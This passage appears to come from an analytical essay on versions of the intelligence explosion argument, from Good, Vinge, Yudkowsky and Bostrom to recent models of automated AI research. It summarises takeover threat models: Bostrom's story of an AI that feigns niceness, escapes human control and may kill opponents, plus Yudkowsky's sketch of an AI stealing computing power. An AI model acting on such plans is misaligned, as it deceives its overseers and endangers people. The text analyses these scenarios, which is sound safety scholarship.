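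The superteacher, Hanson's tools and Alexander's result apply to both versions, because they concern what happens after the first machine starts designing. Alexander's result is the easiest to avoid, since real designers seldom know that the machines they design are truthful. The other two are harder to answer by argument alone, because they depend on how much of each improvement reaches the next designer, which has to be measured.

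## How Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom restated the premise

Good's ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity before it designs better machines. The best-known later versions of his argument reach the same conclusion, but most of them require less of the first machine. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), it only has to become better than its programmers at designing AI, and it acquires its other abilities afterwards. This change to the argument happened gradually, over about twenty years.

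### Vinge's superhumanity

In *Technological Singularity*, a version of his essay that treats Good's two claims as one, Vinge (1993) predicts that minds more intelligent than humans will take over technical progress. He calls this event the Singularity and says that superhumanity is its essence. Von Neumann had used the word "singularity" decades earlier, but Vinge thinks he meant ordinary progress, which alone would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

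Like Good, Vinge treats the making of better minds as part of a wider ability. He argues that greater-than-human intelligence will speed up progress in general, and he sees no reason why that progress would not include making still more intelligent minds. He doesn't list the tasks at which such a mind must be better, but he thinks it should be more than fast. He calls a human-equivalent mind running at very high speed only "weak superhumanity", and he asks whether a thousand years of a dog's life would "add up to any human insight".

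Vinge also considers superhuman intelligence that arises from networks together with their users, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. He thinks amplifying human intelligence is very likely a much easier route than pure AI, and that a PhD with a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. In such a pair, the person supplies the breadth, so the machine could be quite narrow.

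Design also matters in Vinge's essay before any superhuman mind exists. In his scenario for how the Singularity might fail to happen, hardware performance levels off in the early 2000s because people cannot automate the design work needed to improve it further. The hardware would be very powerful, but nothing would "wake up" and the runaway would never start.

How long automated design would have to keep improving hardware depends on how far computers are from matching the brain. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop at which one minority thought the largest computers were within three orders of magnitude of the brain. Another minority held a view of neurons that would make the gap as large as ten orders of magnitude. If computing power doubles every 18 months, closing a gap of three orders of magnitude takes about 15 years, and closing a gap of ten takes about 50.

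Vinge's examples of existing automation are programs for computer-aided design and symbolic mathematics, which take over drudgery but don't surpass people at inventing anything. In his essay, narrow design skill comes first and may be necessary, but runaway progress still requires a superhuman intelligence.

### Yudkowsky's seed AI

The LessWrong wiki entry *Seed AI* credits Yudkowsky with the term "seed AI", which means an artificial general intelligence that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own code without human help. The program would probably begin with minimal intelligence and reach the human level or beyond after many rewrites.

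"General" here refers to the range of the program's abilities, not their level. A small child, for example, can learn to cook, argue and draw, but is bad at all three. Good's 1965 definition requires both a full range of abilities and a superhuman level, whereas the seed AI needs only the range. It is therefore closer to Good's "baby Newton" of 1962.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) says that by intelligence he usually means "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization is the ability to steer events towards preferred outcomes, as Deep Blue steers a chessboard towards a win. Deep Blue is not cross-domain, because it only plays chess. Neither are bees, which build hives, or beavers, which build dams. A human engineer is, because she can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Natural selection also works across domains, but it is less efficient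 than the engineer because it is far slower.

By this definition, a machine superior only at design would not be very intelligent. But Yudkowsky warns that the definition may not suit the intelligence explosion, and he doesn't want to settle what will happen by definition. He says that if a program does something mysterious to its own code for a week and emerges able to invent molecular technology, any definition of "self-improvement" that excludes this is the wrong one.

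### Returns on reinvested thinking

The key issue for Yudkowsky is the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more thinking ability a system gains when it uses its thinking to build larger, faster or better-designed minds. He illustrates this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, although he doesn't offer it as an argument by analogy. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It would have levelled off if the average had been below 1.

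He describes three cases for AI:

- **k below 1.** Each steady gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, so reinvestment soon stops paying. Millions of artificial von Neumanns would accomplish only logarithmically more than one.
- **k slightly above 1.** AI gradually speeds up a world economy that already grows exponentially, and no single system contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress.
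- **k far above 1, with quick reinvestment.** The first system to reach this point improves so fast that it leaves everything else behind.

Yudkowsky leans towards the third, because an AI could turn its gains into a better brain, which people have never been able to do. This is a reason to expect higher returns than people have had, but it doesn't establish the value of k, and he admits that nobody has a strong grasp of how hard it is to improve a general AI. As in the design-only version, other abilities affect k only if they make the reinvested work more productive.

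### How little the first machine might need

Yudkowsky writes that Good's condition "seems sufficient, but far more than necessary", and he worries that it distracts people from much weaker assumptions that would probably be enough.

He tries to set bounds on what an explosion requires. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, though by one simple estimate it went through 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms first. Human AI researchers have far more insight but have tried far fewer designs, and they had not set off an explosion in some sixty years of work. A machine could fall between the two, with poorer ideas than a computer scientist but many more of them. It could also use each improvement immediately in its next search, which natural selection could not do.

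He sets the upper limit at an AI equivalent of von Neumann that explores computer science at greater length, and along more lines at once, than any earlier designers did. He reasons that if that machine couldn't build something better than itself, people couldn't either. His median guess is a machine much more capable than an improved genetic algorithm but significantly less capable than the von Neumann equivalent. He says this guess comes mostly from ignorance.

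Every machine in this range falls short of ultraintelligence. One might be very good at computer science, for example, but not yet good at manipulating people. In a note, Yudkowsky imagines a less capable system, with the general intelligence of *Homo erectus* but outsized programming ability, which might improve itself to the human level. Elsewhere in the paper he considers a specialised programming AI that runs at high speed and has less general intelligence than a mouse, which is very nearly the machine of the design-only version. If it failed, he suggests, an outside observer would see researchers build many dumb, specialised systems that benefit from improving themselves but all stall at about the same point.

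He also takes the opposite possibility seriously. Mice would have trouble doing better than chance at modifying mice, and running an optimizing compiler on itself doesn't produce an explosion. The compiler makes programs run faster, so when applied to its own code it becomes a faster compiler that still produces the same output, and a second pass changes nothing. If AI design is like this, people will have to do most of the improving until a machine can do real computer science.

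In Yudkowsky's sketch of a fast explosion, the machine first rewrites its software and buys or steals computing power. When those gains run out, it is clever enough to predict the structures of proteins. It then orders custom proteins from laboratories by email and uses them to build molecular factories. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a specialised program, largely solved the problem of predicting protein structures in 2020 without an explosion, so at least that ability did not have to come after one.

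Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon come closest to stating the design premise by itself, in a 2012 survey that Yudkowsky recommends. The feedback loop they describe begins once people have built an AI that is better than humans at designing AI. They don't require it to be better at anything else, although they discuss human-level AI at length and presumably expected this skill to appear in a fairly general machine.

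### From better designer to superintelligence

Bostrom defines superintelligence much as Good defined ultraintelligence, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. "Virtually" allows a few weaknesses, which Good's "all" does not. A bigger difference is that Good's definition describes the machine that starts the explosion, while Bostrom's describes its result.

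His sixth chapter tells how a machine might get from one to the other and then take over the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group on the book, summarises the story, which has four phases:

1. Researchers make a seed AI. They do most of the work at first, but it becomes increasingly helpful at improving itself.
2. The AI becomes better at AI design than the researchers and takes over as the main force behind its own improvement. An intelligence explosion follows, during which it develops the abilities it still lacks.
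3. It forms a long-term plan, pretends to be nice and, if necessary, escapes from human control.
4. It carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

The third phase requires social and political skill, which the machine need not have had when the explosion began. Bostrom names six "superpowers" that would matter for a takeover: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. Intelligence amplification leads to the other five. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog summary of the same chapter, quotes Bostrom as writing that "all other intellectual abilities are within a system's indirect reach".

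This reverses Good's inference. Good derived skill at design from general superiority, and Bostrom derives general superiority from skill at design.

| Version | Before the explosion | Only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Superiority at every intellectual activity | A greater lead |
| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence, after automated design has kept hardware improving | Still more intelligent minds |
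| Yudkowsky | Enough skill at AI design for reinvestment to pay | Molecular technology, perhaps also skill at manipulating people |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012 | Better-than-human capacity for AI design | Vastly superhuman intelligence |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Better AI design than the programmers | Any superpowers it still lacks, and superiority in virtually all domains |

Unlike Good's inference, Bostrom's is not true by definition. It requires design ability to bring other abilities with it in one of Chalmers's two ways, either within the same machine or through the systems it builds, and the phrase "indirect reach" fits both. Social manipulation looks like a hard case because the machine has to deceive its programmers in the third phase, when it may have had little practice with anyone else. It could learn from records of human behavior or from simulations, but if its first attempt failed,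 it might not get another.

Some members of the reading group doubted that design has to come first. One argued in a comment on *Superintelligence 8* that a machine with superhuman social manipulation could get human AI researchers to help it, and that hacking or economic skill could bring in the money. On that view the argument doesn't need even the design premise, although the early improvements would come only as fast as the researchers could make them.

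A takeover might not require generality at the end either. Bostrom considers which abilities would let a patient, unopposed agent eventually take over much of the reachable universe. According to *Superintelligence 8*, the threshold appears low. Human intelligence would be enough, and so would some sets of skills strong in only a few narrow areas.

Bostrom connects intelligence with power by pointing out that slightly expanded mental faculties allowed people to dominate other animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects that a much larger earlier increase in brain size and complexity had no such effect. He asks whether a supercomputer might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse. A commenter in the reading group questions the role of general intelligence even in the human case, because specific improvements in storing and communicating information may have set people apart. If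 so, a machine could become very powerful through a few abilities, while one that was modestly better at everything might gain little power.

### Optimization power and recalcitrance

In his fourth chapter, Bostrom analyses how fast the explosion would go. He writes the rate of improvement as a ratio:

dI/dt = O / R

I is the system's intelligence, O is optimization power (the skilled effort that goes into improving the system), and R is recalcitrance (the system's resistance to improvement). Optimization power comes from the system itself, the project that runs it and the rest of the world. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the system contributes more than the other two combined. *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's post on this chapter, explains that a feedback loop starts there because smarter machines can improve themselves more than less smart ones can.

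The crossover is a harder test than Good's, which compares the machine with one person at a time. It is also harder than the test in chapter 6's story, where the machine becomes better at AI design than the programmers. A machine could do that while the outside world still contributed most of the useful ideas.

Past the crossover, the outcome depends on how recalcitrance changes. The table assumes that the system does all the work, that its effort equals its intelligence, and that intelligence and recalcitrance both start at 1. Time is in years. Bostrom gives the case of constant recalcitrance, and the others follow from the same equation.

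| Recalcitrance as intelligence grows | Equation | Intelligence after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion | dI/dt = I² | Infinite after one year |
| Stays constant | dI/dt = I | About 22,000 |
| Rises with the square root | dI/dt = √I | 36 |
| Rises in proportion | dI/dt = 1 | 11 |
| Rises with the square | dI/dt = 1/I | 4.6 |

Bostrom also works through a case of falling recalcitrance. Suppose that before the crossover a roughly constant outside effort, c, doubles the system's capacity, I, every 18 months. Constant effort can produce such growth only if recalcitrance falls as 1/I. At the crossover the system's own effort matches c, and from then on dI/dt = (c + I) × I. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, capacity grows a thousandfold within about 18 months, and the formula makes it infinite at exactly 18 months. He offers this only as an illustration and expects physical limits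 to intervene.

The assumption of constant effort is doubtful. Bostrom chose the 18 months to match past progress in computing, but the effort behind that progress kept growing. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* notes that in many industries with exponentially falling costs, production doubles faster than costs halve. The fall in costs may therefore be due to growing effort, which makes the evidence for declining recalcitrance ambiguous. Thorstad's figures on Moore's law also support this reading. If effort grew in step with capacity, the same 18-month doublings would mean that recalcitrance was constant, and a system that took over the work would grow exponentially instead of reaching infinity in a finite time.

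In Bostrom's ratio, *I* is both the quantity that grows, on the left, and the ability within *O* that does the improving. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* finds three conceptions of intelligence in Bostrom's book: the ability to do most or all human cognitive tasks, a quantity along a single dimension, and skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. His definition of superintelligence needs something like the first, while his ratio uses the second. If *I* measures only skill at AI design, the mathematics stays the same, but infinite *I* would then mean only an infinitely good AI designer.

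Several of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance also rely on generality. His takeoff begins when the system reaches the "human baseline", roughly the intellectual capabilities of an ordinary adult with the usual information and tools. The project can then run many copies of the human-level software by buying more computers. If the system runs on a PC, a million dollars would buy enough computers for thousands of copies. The system might also become much more capable by quickly reading the internet. A machine superior only at designing machines could use the extra computers for more design work, but it would get little from the internet unless it could already read or could design something that read for it.

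Bostrom treats superiority in nearly everything as a result of the explosion, though in chapter 4 ordinary human breadth still helps to start it. He concludes that a fast or medium takeoff, lasting anywhere from minutes to years, looks more likely than a slow one lasting decades. He doesn't rule out a slow takeoff, because nobody has yet characterised the recalcitrance curve well.

### Hanson on one project against the world

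Robin Hanson responded to the book in 2014. He expects machines to become better than people at nearly every mental task eventually, perhaps after centuries. But he finds it hard to accept a *local* explosion, in which a single project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources starts with a machine that one person can usually beat and, within weeks, has one that takes over the world.

Such a project would have to improve software faster than everyone else put together. Hanson grants that better software makes it easier to write more software. But if this feedback works nearly as well outside the project as inside it, the project catches up only slowly. Suppose it starts with a thousandth of the rest of the world's ability to improve AI. If its ability doubles every 11 months and everyone else's every 12, it needs about 110 years to catch up. If its ability instead doubles every month,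 it needs about 11 months. Secrecy would stop others from using the project's discoveries, but would also cost the project the revenue from selling them.

Hanson doubts that anyone can usefully specialise in innovation itself, which is one way a small project might get ahead. As in his post on betterness, he treats intelligence as a collection of separate abilities. A system that innovates well across a wide range probably needs thousands of good software modules, and it has to get better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. In nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw the choice between reasonable overall architectures make a huge difference.

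This objection is harder for Bostrom to answer than for Good. Good's machine has every module it needs by definition, but Bostrom's can start with fewer and has to produce many of them during the explosion, in the same few weeks. Like the betterness objection, this one is weaker against the design-only version.

Yudkowsky had already answered part of this in 2013. He argued that whether one system can pull ahead depends on whether others can use its improvements. Poorer countries catch up because knowledge crosses borders, whereas chimpanzees never caught up with early humans, because human genes didn't reach them. AI projects would resemble the second case if their designs were too different to share code or if they kept their methods secret. He expected a local explosion mainly because he expected very high returns on reinvestment, but he conceded that sharing had sped up progress in open-source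 chess programs and that this had shifted his view somewhat. When a reader pointed Hanson to the passage, Hanson replied that it confirmed how much weight Yudkowsky put on architecture, which Hanson still didn't consider that important.

Bostrom's own answer is about the leader's advantages. Companies become harder to manage as they grow, partly because employees have their own aims, which the parts of an AI need not have. He also looks at six strategic technologies of the twentieth century and finds that the second superpower acquired them 1 to 60 months after the first. A takeoff that lasted days or weeks would be over before a rival could catch up. This is a good reason to expect a single winner if the takeoff is fast, but it doesn't answer Hanson's question of why the takeoff would be fast.

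A commenter also replied that big changes often come from asking a new question rather than building better modules. The commenter cites Ignaz Semmelweis, who reduced deaths in childbirth by having doctors wash their hands, and Malcolm McLean, who made the container, rather than the cargo inside it, the unit of shipping. These cases show that one insight can be very valuable, but they don't support a takeoff within weeks, since many doctors resisted Semmelweis for years and ports had to install new cranes for the containers.

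Hanson later framed the issue as whether progress is "lumpy", arriving in a few large pieces. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argues that it usually isn't, because citations of academic papers aren't lumpy in any field and most innovation consists of many small advances and an occasional larger one. This is fair evidence about the usual case, but a local explosion would need only one exception.

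Good's conclusion doesn't depend on a local explosion. Yudkowsky also describes a global one, in which many AI systems trade improvements and none could explode alone. People would mostly be left out of this exchange, because new algorithms don't transfer easily to human brains. In that case, machines would leave human intelligence far behind even if Hanson is right about the single project.

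## Arguments that need only automated AI research

The explosion in Bostrom's story begins when a machine becomes better at AI design than its programmers. Several other arguments have a similar starting point but specify it in more detail. They depend on AI research automation, meaning that AI systems do the work of developing better AI systems. Like the design-only version, they don't depend on how well those systems practise law or medicine. Most also include formulas and estimates, which show how much the conclusion depends on factors other than generality.

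### Drexler's services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler dropped the single machine from the argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He thought earlier studies had modelled superintelligence too closely on a mind, as one rational agent pursuing its goals. He proposed looking instead at how people produce AI systems and what those systems do.

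His slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), give the reasoning in short steps:

1. AI systems come from research and development.
2. Research and development is "a bunch of tasks to automate".
3. AI systems perform tasks, so they can come to perform these.
4. The result is "recursive technology improvement", in which AI systems help to produce better AI systems.
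5. This leads to comprehensive AI services, a range of systems that between them can do the tasks people do, and more.

Each system in this sequence needs to do only a few things well. One service might prepare training data, another might propose changes to a network, and a third might look for errors in the trained result. If a hospital wanted a program that reads X-rays, the same services could develop one. In a talk at EA Global (2018), Drexler said that agents are useful products of such a technology but not central to it. He avoids the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) because people who use it usually mean an agent.

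Drexler keeps generality, saying that "comprehensive" in comprehensive AI services (CAIS) plays the role of "general" in AGI. His services can do everything because they can develop whatever is missing, whereas Good's machine can do everything itself from the start. In Chalmers's terms, Drexler's services need only H′, the capacity to create systems with some ability H, and not H itself.

The fifth step is therefore a larger claim than the fourth. Services that develop AI could keep improving one another before anyone had developed a service for medicine. For the services to become comprehensive, those that develop AI must be able to develop a system for almost any task, including tasks such as diplomacy, where it is hard to tell how well a new system works. The steps also support the existence of a feedback loop without establishing its speed, so the loop could run slowly or fade.

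The main objection is that developers might prefer one general system to an assembly of services. OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report, and a single later model in that series can write code, translate and answer legal questions. A customer may also want one agent to pursue an open-ended goal, such as making money, with little supervision. Both points are evidence against the forecast that companies will build specialised services. They weaken the argument less, because it requires only that such services could automate AI research.

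### A software intelligence explosion

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider how fast the loop would run. They start from "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation" (ASARA), which can do every task in AI research and development and could replace any remote research worker at the leading AI companies. They then assume that no computer hardware is added. If AI progress still kept getting faster through better algorithms, data and training methods alone, that would be a software intelligence explosion. Holding the hardware fixed sets aside the sceptics' usual objection that chip factories would limit the pace of progress.

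Progress would speed up at least once, when such systems arrived. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that can train one can probably run hundreds of thousands of copies afterwards. Eth and Davidson expect that number to reach many millions within a few years. The copies might be slow at first. If each took thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months, and guess that the doubling time might fall to a month or two.

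Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on a quantity they call r. It is the number of times software performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, meaning all the research anyone has done so far. Let A be software performance and R cumulative research, in units that make both equal to 1 at the start:

- By the definition of r, A = R^r, so R = A^(1/r).
- Each doubling of A therefore multiplies R by 2^(1/r), and it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it.
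- In the simple case, AI systems do all the research, and the amount they do per month is proportional to A. Each doubling of A then doubles the speed of research.
- Doing 2^(1/r) times the work at twice the speed takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

Research also speeds up during each doubling, but in the same way every time, so the ratio still holds. Doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. The table shows how much difference this makes when the first doubling takes a month. Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold.

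| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 54 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.7 months |

Eth and Davidson's figures agree with the formula. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the second to fifth doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year. They think this is perhaps similar to the current yearly improvement of leading AI systems, which also benefit from better hardware and higher spending. In their fast example, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, which corresponds to r = 3. For any r above 1, the formula gives infinite performance in a finite time, about nine months at r = 1.2. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to bring r down before then, though they see no reason for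 those limits to be just above the level of the first ASARA systems.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the loop with imaginary AI researchers that write papers. Each paper slightly reduces the computing power needed to run a researcher, so more of them fit on the same hardware, but no researcher gets better at anything. This is enough for an explosion if r is above 1, so the condition on r contains no generality premise. But the explosion is only growth in the number of identical researchers, and Good meant more than that. Outside the illustration, Eth and Davidson also count new capabilities, and treat software as having doubled when its cognitive output rises as much as it would if its efficiency doubled. The output that matters for the feedback loop is AI research.

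### Estimates of r

To estimate r, one compares the growth of software performance with the growth of research effort. The research group Epoch did this for several kinds of software, mostly measuring effort by the number of researchers. Its central estimates, as Eth and Davidson report them, are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these. Its range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is 0.8 to 2.4, so even in this case r could be above or below 1.

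They then adjust the estimate upwards. Most of the data measure the compute needed to train a system to a fixed standard, which leaves out improvements made after training, such as better prompting. Including those might raise r by up to a factor of two, and including new capabilities might plausibly double it again. Their best guess for r is therefore about 1 to 4.

The main objection to these estimates is that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period they cover. Researchers may have found better algorithms largely because they could run more and larger experiments. Each increase in scale may also have made new, easy discoveries possible. With fixed hardware, both sources of progress would run out.

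Eth and Davidson offer several replies. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same computers. Small experiments can also replace large ones, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers might design their experiments better, or turn to methods that need little computing power. They still lower their estimate of r to about 0.5 to 2. At r = 0.5 each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at r = 2 it takes 71% as long, so the new range includes both progress that soon stalls and progress that keeps accelerating.

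The lower figure may still be too high if good algorithms are useful only on large computers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A measures the quality of the algorithms and T the computing power available for training. If T stays at 10, capability rises with A until A reaches 10, then stays at 100 however good the algorithms become. They add that researchers may have found algorithms that need large computers because they expected computing power to grow. Automated researchers with fixed hardware would have a reason to look for algorithms that don't.

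Training time is another limit, since training each new generation can take months. Eth and Davidson reply that part of each efficiency gain could go into shorter training. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for building a more powerful system. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows that growth cannot become infinite in finite time unless the time needed to go once around the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. Suppose each generation takes three months, and the first doubles ability, the next quadruples it, the one after multiplies it by eight, and so on. After two years, ability would be almost 70 billion times its starting level.

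### From AI research to everything else

None of these formulas shows what else the resulting systems could do. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, includes that transition in its sequence of milestones. Its model of December 2025 defines them roughly as follows:

- An **automated coder** can do all of an AI company's coding, replacing the entire coding staff.
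- A **superhuman AI researcher** can do all of the company's AI research and development, which makes the human researchers obsolete.
- A **superintelligent AI researcher** is further ahead of the company's best human researcher than that person is of the median one, by a factor of two.
- A **top-expert-dominating AI** is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
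- An **artificial superintelligence** is twice as far ahead of the best humans as they are of the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The definitions of the coder and of both AI researchers mention only work inside an AI company, while the last two definitions cover virtually everything people do with their minds. To get from the first group to the second, ability in AI research has to produce ability in other fields. The final milestone is close to Bostrom's superintelligence, and the project, like Bostrom, places generality at the end of the process.

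One reason to expect the transition is that AI research, by definition, includes developing systems for other kinds of work, such as giving legal advice. A machine that can do all AI research can therefore presumably develop a legal advice system without knowing any law beforehand. But it would still need legal data or some way of checking whether the advice was good, and a definition can't supply either.

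Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reason, though only as a possibility. A narrow system optimizing only its benchmark scores might discover algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use. Applied to other work, these algorithms could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. Cunningham and colleagues also find it plausible that AI research agents will make concrete progress on benchmarks while remaining less effective at the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new environments. If so, the sequence could stop for a long time at a superhuman AI researcher.

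### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and his eight co-authors are also economists. They avoid the phrase "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term, because people use it for anything from a technology that contributes to its own improvement to one that has fully automated it. In its place they define three stages:

- **R&D automatability** means that AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost.
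- **Self-sustaining acceleration** means that AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power.
- An **intelligence explosion** means that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

They cite Good as treating full automation of AI research as sufficient for acceleration, and reply that an intelligence explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or another input runs short. They quote his sentence about designing better machines but not his definition, so in effect they read him as giving the design-only version. Like Thorstad's objections, their criticism applies equally to Good's own version.

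Their basic model contains two feedback loops. In one, better algorithms make further improvements easier or harder to find. In the other, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds improvements faster. They measure each link by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress in algorithms accelerates by itself if

(effect of algorithms on the rate of improvement) + (effect of AI capability on that rate) × (effect of algorithms on AI capability) > 1.

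Suppose the first effect is 0.5 and a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.8% more capable. If a 1% increase in capability speeds up improvement by 0.5%, the total is 0.9 and growth fades. If it speeds up improvement by 0.7%, the total is 1.06 and growth accelerates.

Cunningham and colleagues then divide capability into narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, and broad capability, which contributes to the wider economy. Only narrow capability appears in the condition, so AI research could accelerate by itself even if the machines never became better at other work. This is the design-only version in mathematical form. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They admit that the division is too clean, because the tasks that improve quickly would probably be those with results that are easy to check, which include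 much of mathematics and programming as well as AI research.

For broad capability to accelerate too, the sum must still exceed 1 after adding another term. This term is negative if each further percentage improvement in algorithms brings a smaller percentage gain in broad capability than the last. If the sum is 1.1 and the extra term is −0.3, the total is 0.8, so algorithms would improve faster and faster while the growth of broad capability slowed. The paper suggests that a shortage of data about other kinds of work could have this effect.

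Uneven ability can also stop the process within AI research, much as unautomated work limits any design project. If training a model takes two computations that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, the total compute needed can fall by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a "growth spurt". Some algorithms also have little room to improve. One that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

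*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) raises the same worry. It compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. The agent contributes to research, but so far it has found only the easy improvements, like a robot that picks only the low-hanging fruit. If the harder improvements stay out of its reach, an impressive early contribution is little evidence of how long the progress will last.

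Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate how close the loop now is to accelerating. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, and they estimate that each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises their measure of capability by about 6.5%. The loop then accelerates only if each additional point on the index makes AI research about 15% more productive, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if AI had made Anthropic's engineers four times as productive over that period, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate, the gain would be only 9% per point.

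By this calculation, AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, although the authors expect the gain per point to be rising. The calculation has a weakness, because the condition, by their own distinction, depends on narrow capability, while the index averages over many skills. If skill at AI research improves faster than the other skills, a point on the index will no longer correspond to a fixed amount of research ability.

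### Hinton, Bengio and others on automated research

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less, which requires much less than infinite progress. The paper's 21 co-authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, as well as Eth and Davidson.

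They say that a software-driven explosion, as they define it, requires self-sustaining acceleration, as Cunningham defines it. This seems too strong. In Eth and Davidson's slow example, with r = 0.7, the first five doublings take about ten months, rather than the two and a half years they would take at one every six months. Years of advances would fit into months even though progress was slowing throughout.

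Here, as in Eth and Davidson's argument, AI systems add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. If a day of research takes 500,000 tokens, that is enough for 20 million researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power to run than today's. It also treats researchers as interchangeable, though Chan and colleagues say that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

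Chan and colleagues use estimates of the returns to research by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values of r for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. Using the averages, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if nothing else slowed it down.

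That calculation relies on a questionable value of λ. Chan and colleagues model the growth of software as dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ, where E is research effort, and define r as λ/β. Eth and Davidson's simple case corresponds to λ = 1. Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. But λ = 1.40 means that twice as many researchers produce about 2.6 times as much progress, whereas Chan and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that additional researchers bring diminishing returns because they might duplicate each other's work. With the same r and λ = 1, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, treat diminishing returns to parallel labour as a separate parameter.

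Chan and colleagues do not require generality either. They note that an explosion could produce systems that are superhuman in some domains, such as certain fields of science, but not in others, such as handling physical objects. Systems might also surpass people in cybersecurity and mathematics long before they do so generally, which would give society more time to respond. But Chan and colleagues also write that an explosion could take AI past human experts "across most domains", and this broader result needs more than a high value of r.

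Chan and colleagues' discussion of data shows that the argument also depends on how models get feedback. In mathematics and programming, recent models have learned by attempting problems and checking which attempts succeed. AI research suits this method because an agent can change a training procedure and quickly see whether it has improved. In biology and other fields, progress may depend on real-world feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive. Chan and colleagues leave open how widely the method will work.

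## Existing systems that design machines

AI systems already do some of the work of designing AI systems, and they are far better than people at parts of it. To satisfy the design premise, a machine must also be better than people at choosing what to build, judging the result and recognising a dead end. On the evidence up to November 2026, no existing system surpasses people in all of these tasks.

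### Neural architecture search

In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google built a neural network, called the controller, that designed other neural networks. Their method is known as neural architecture search. The controller described a network piece by piece. The system then trained that network to classify pictures, measured its accuracy, and used the accuracy as a reward to adjust the controller. After 12,800 attempts, the best network misclassified 3.65% of the pictures in a standard test, slightly fewer than a comparable network that people had designed.

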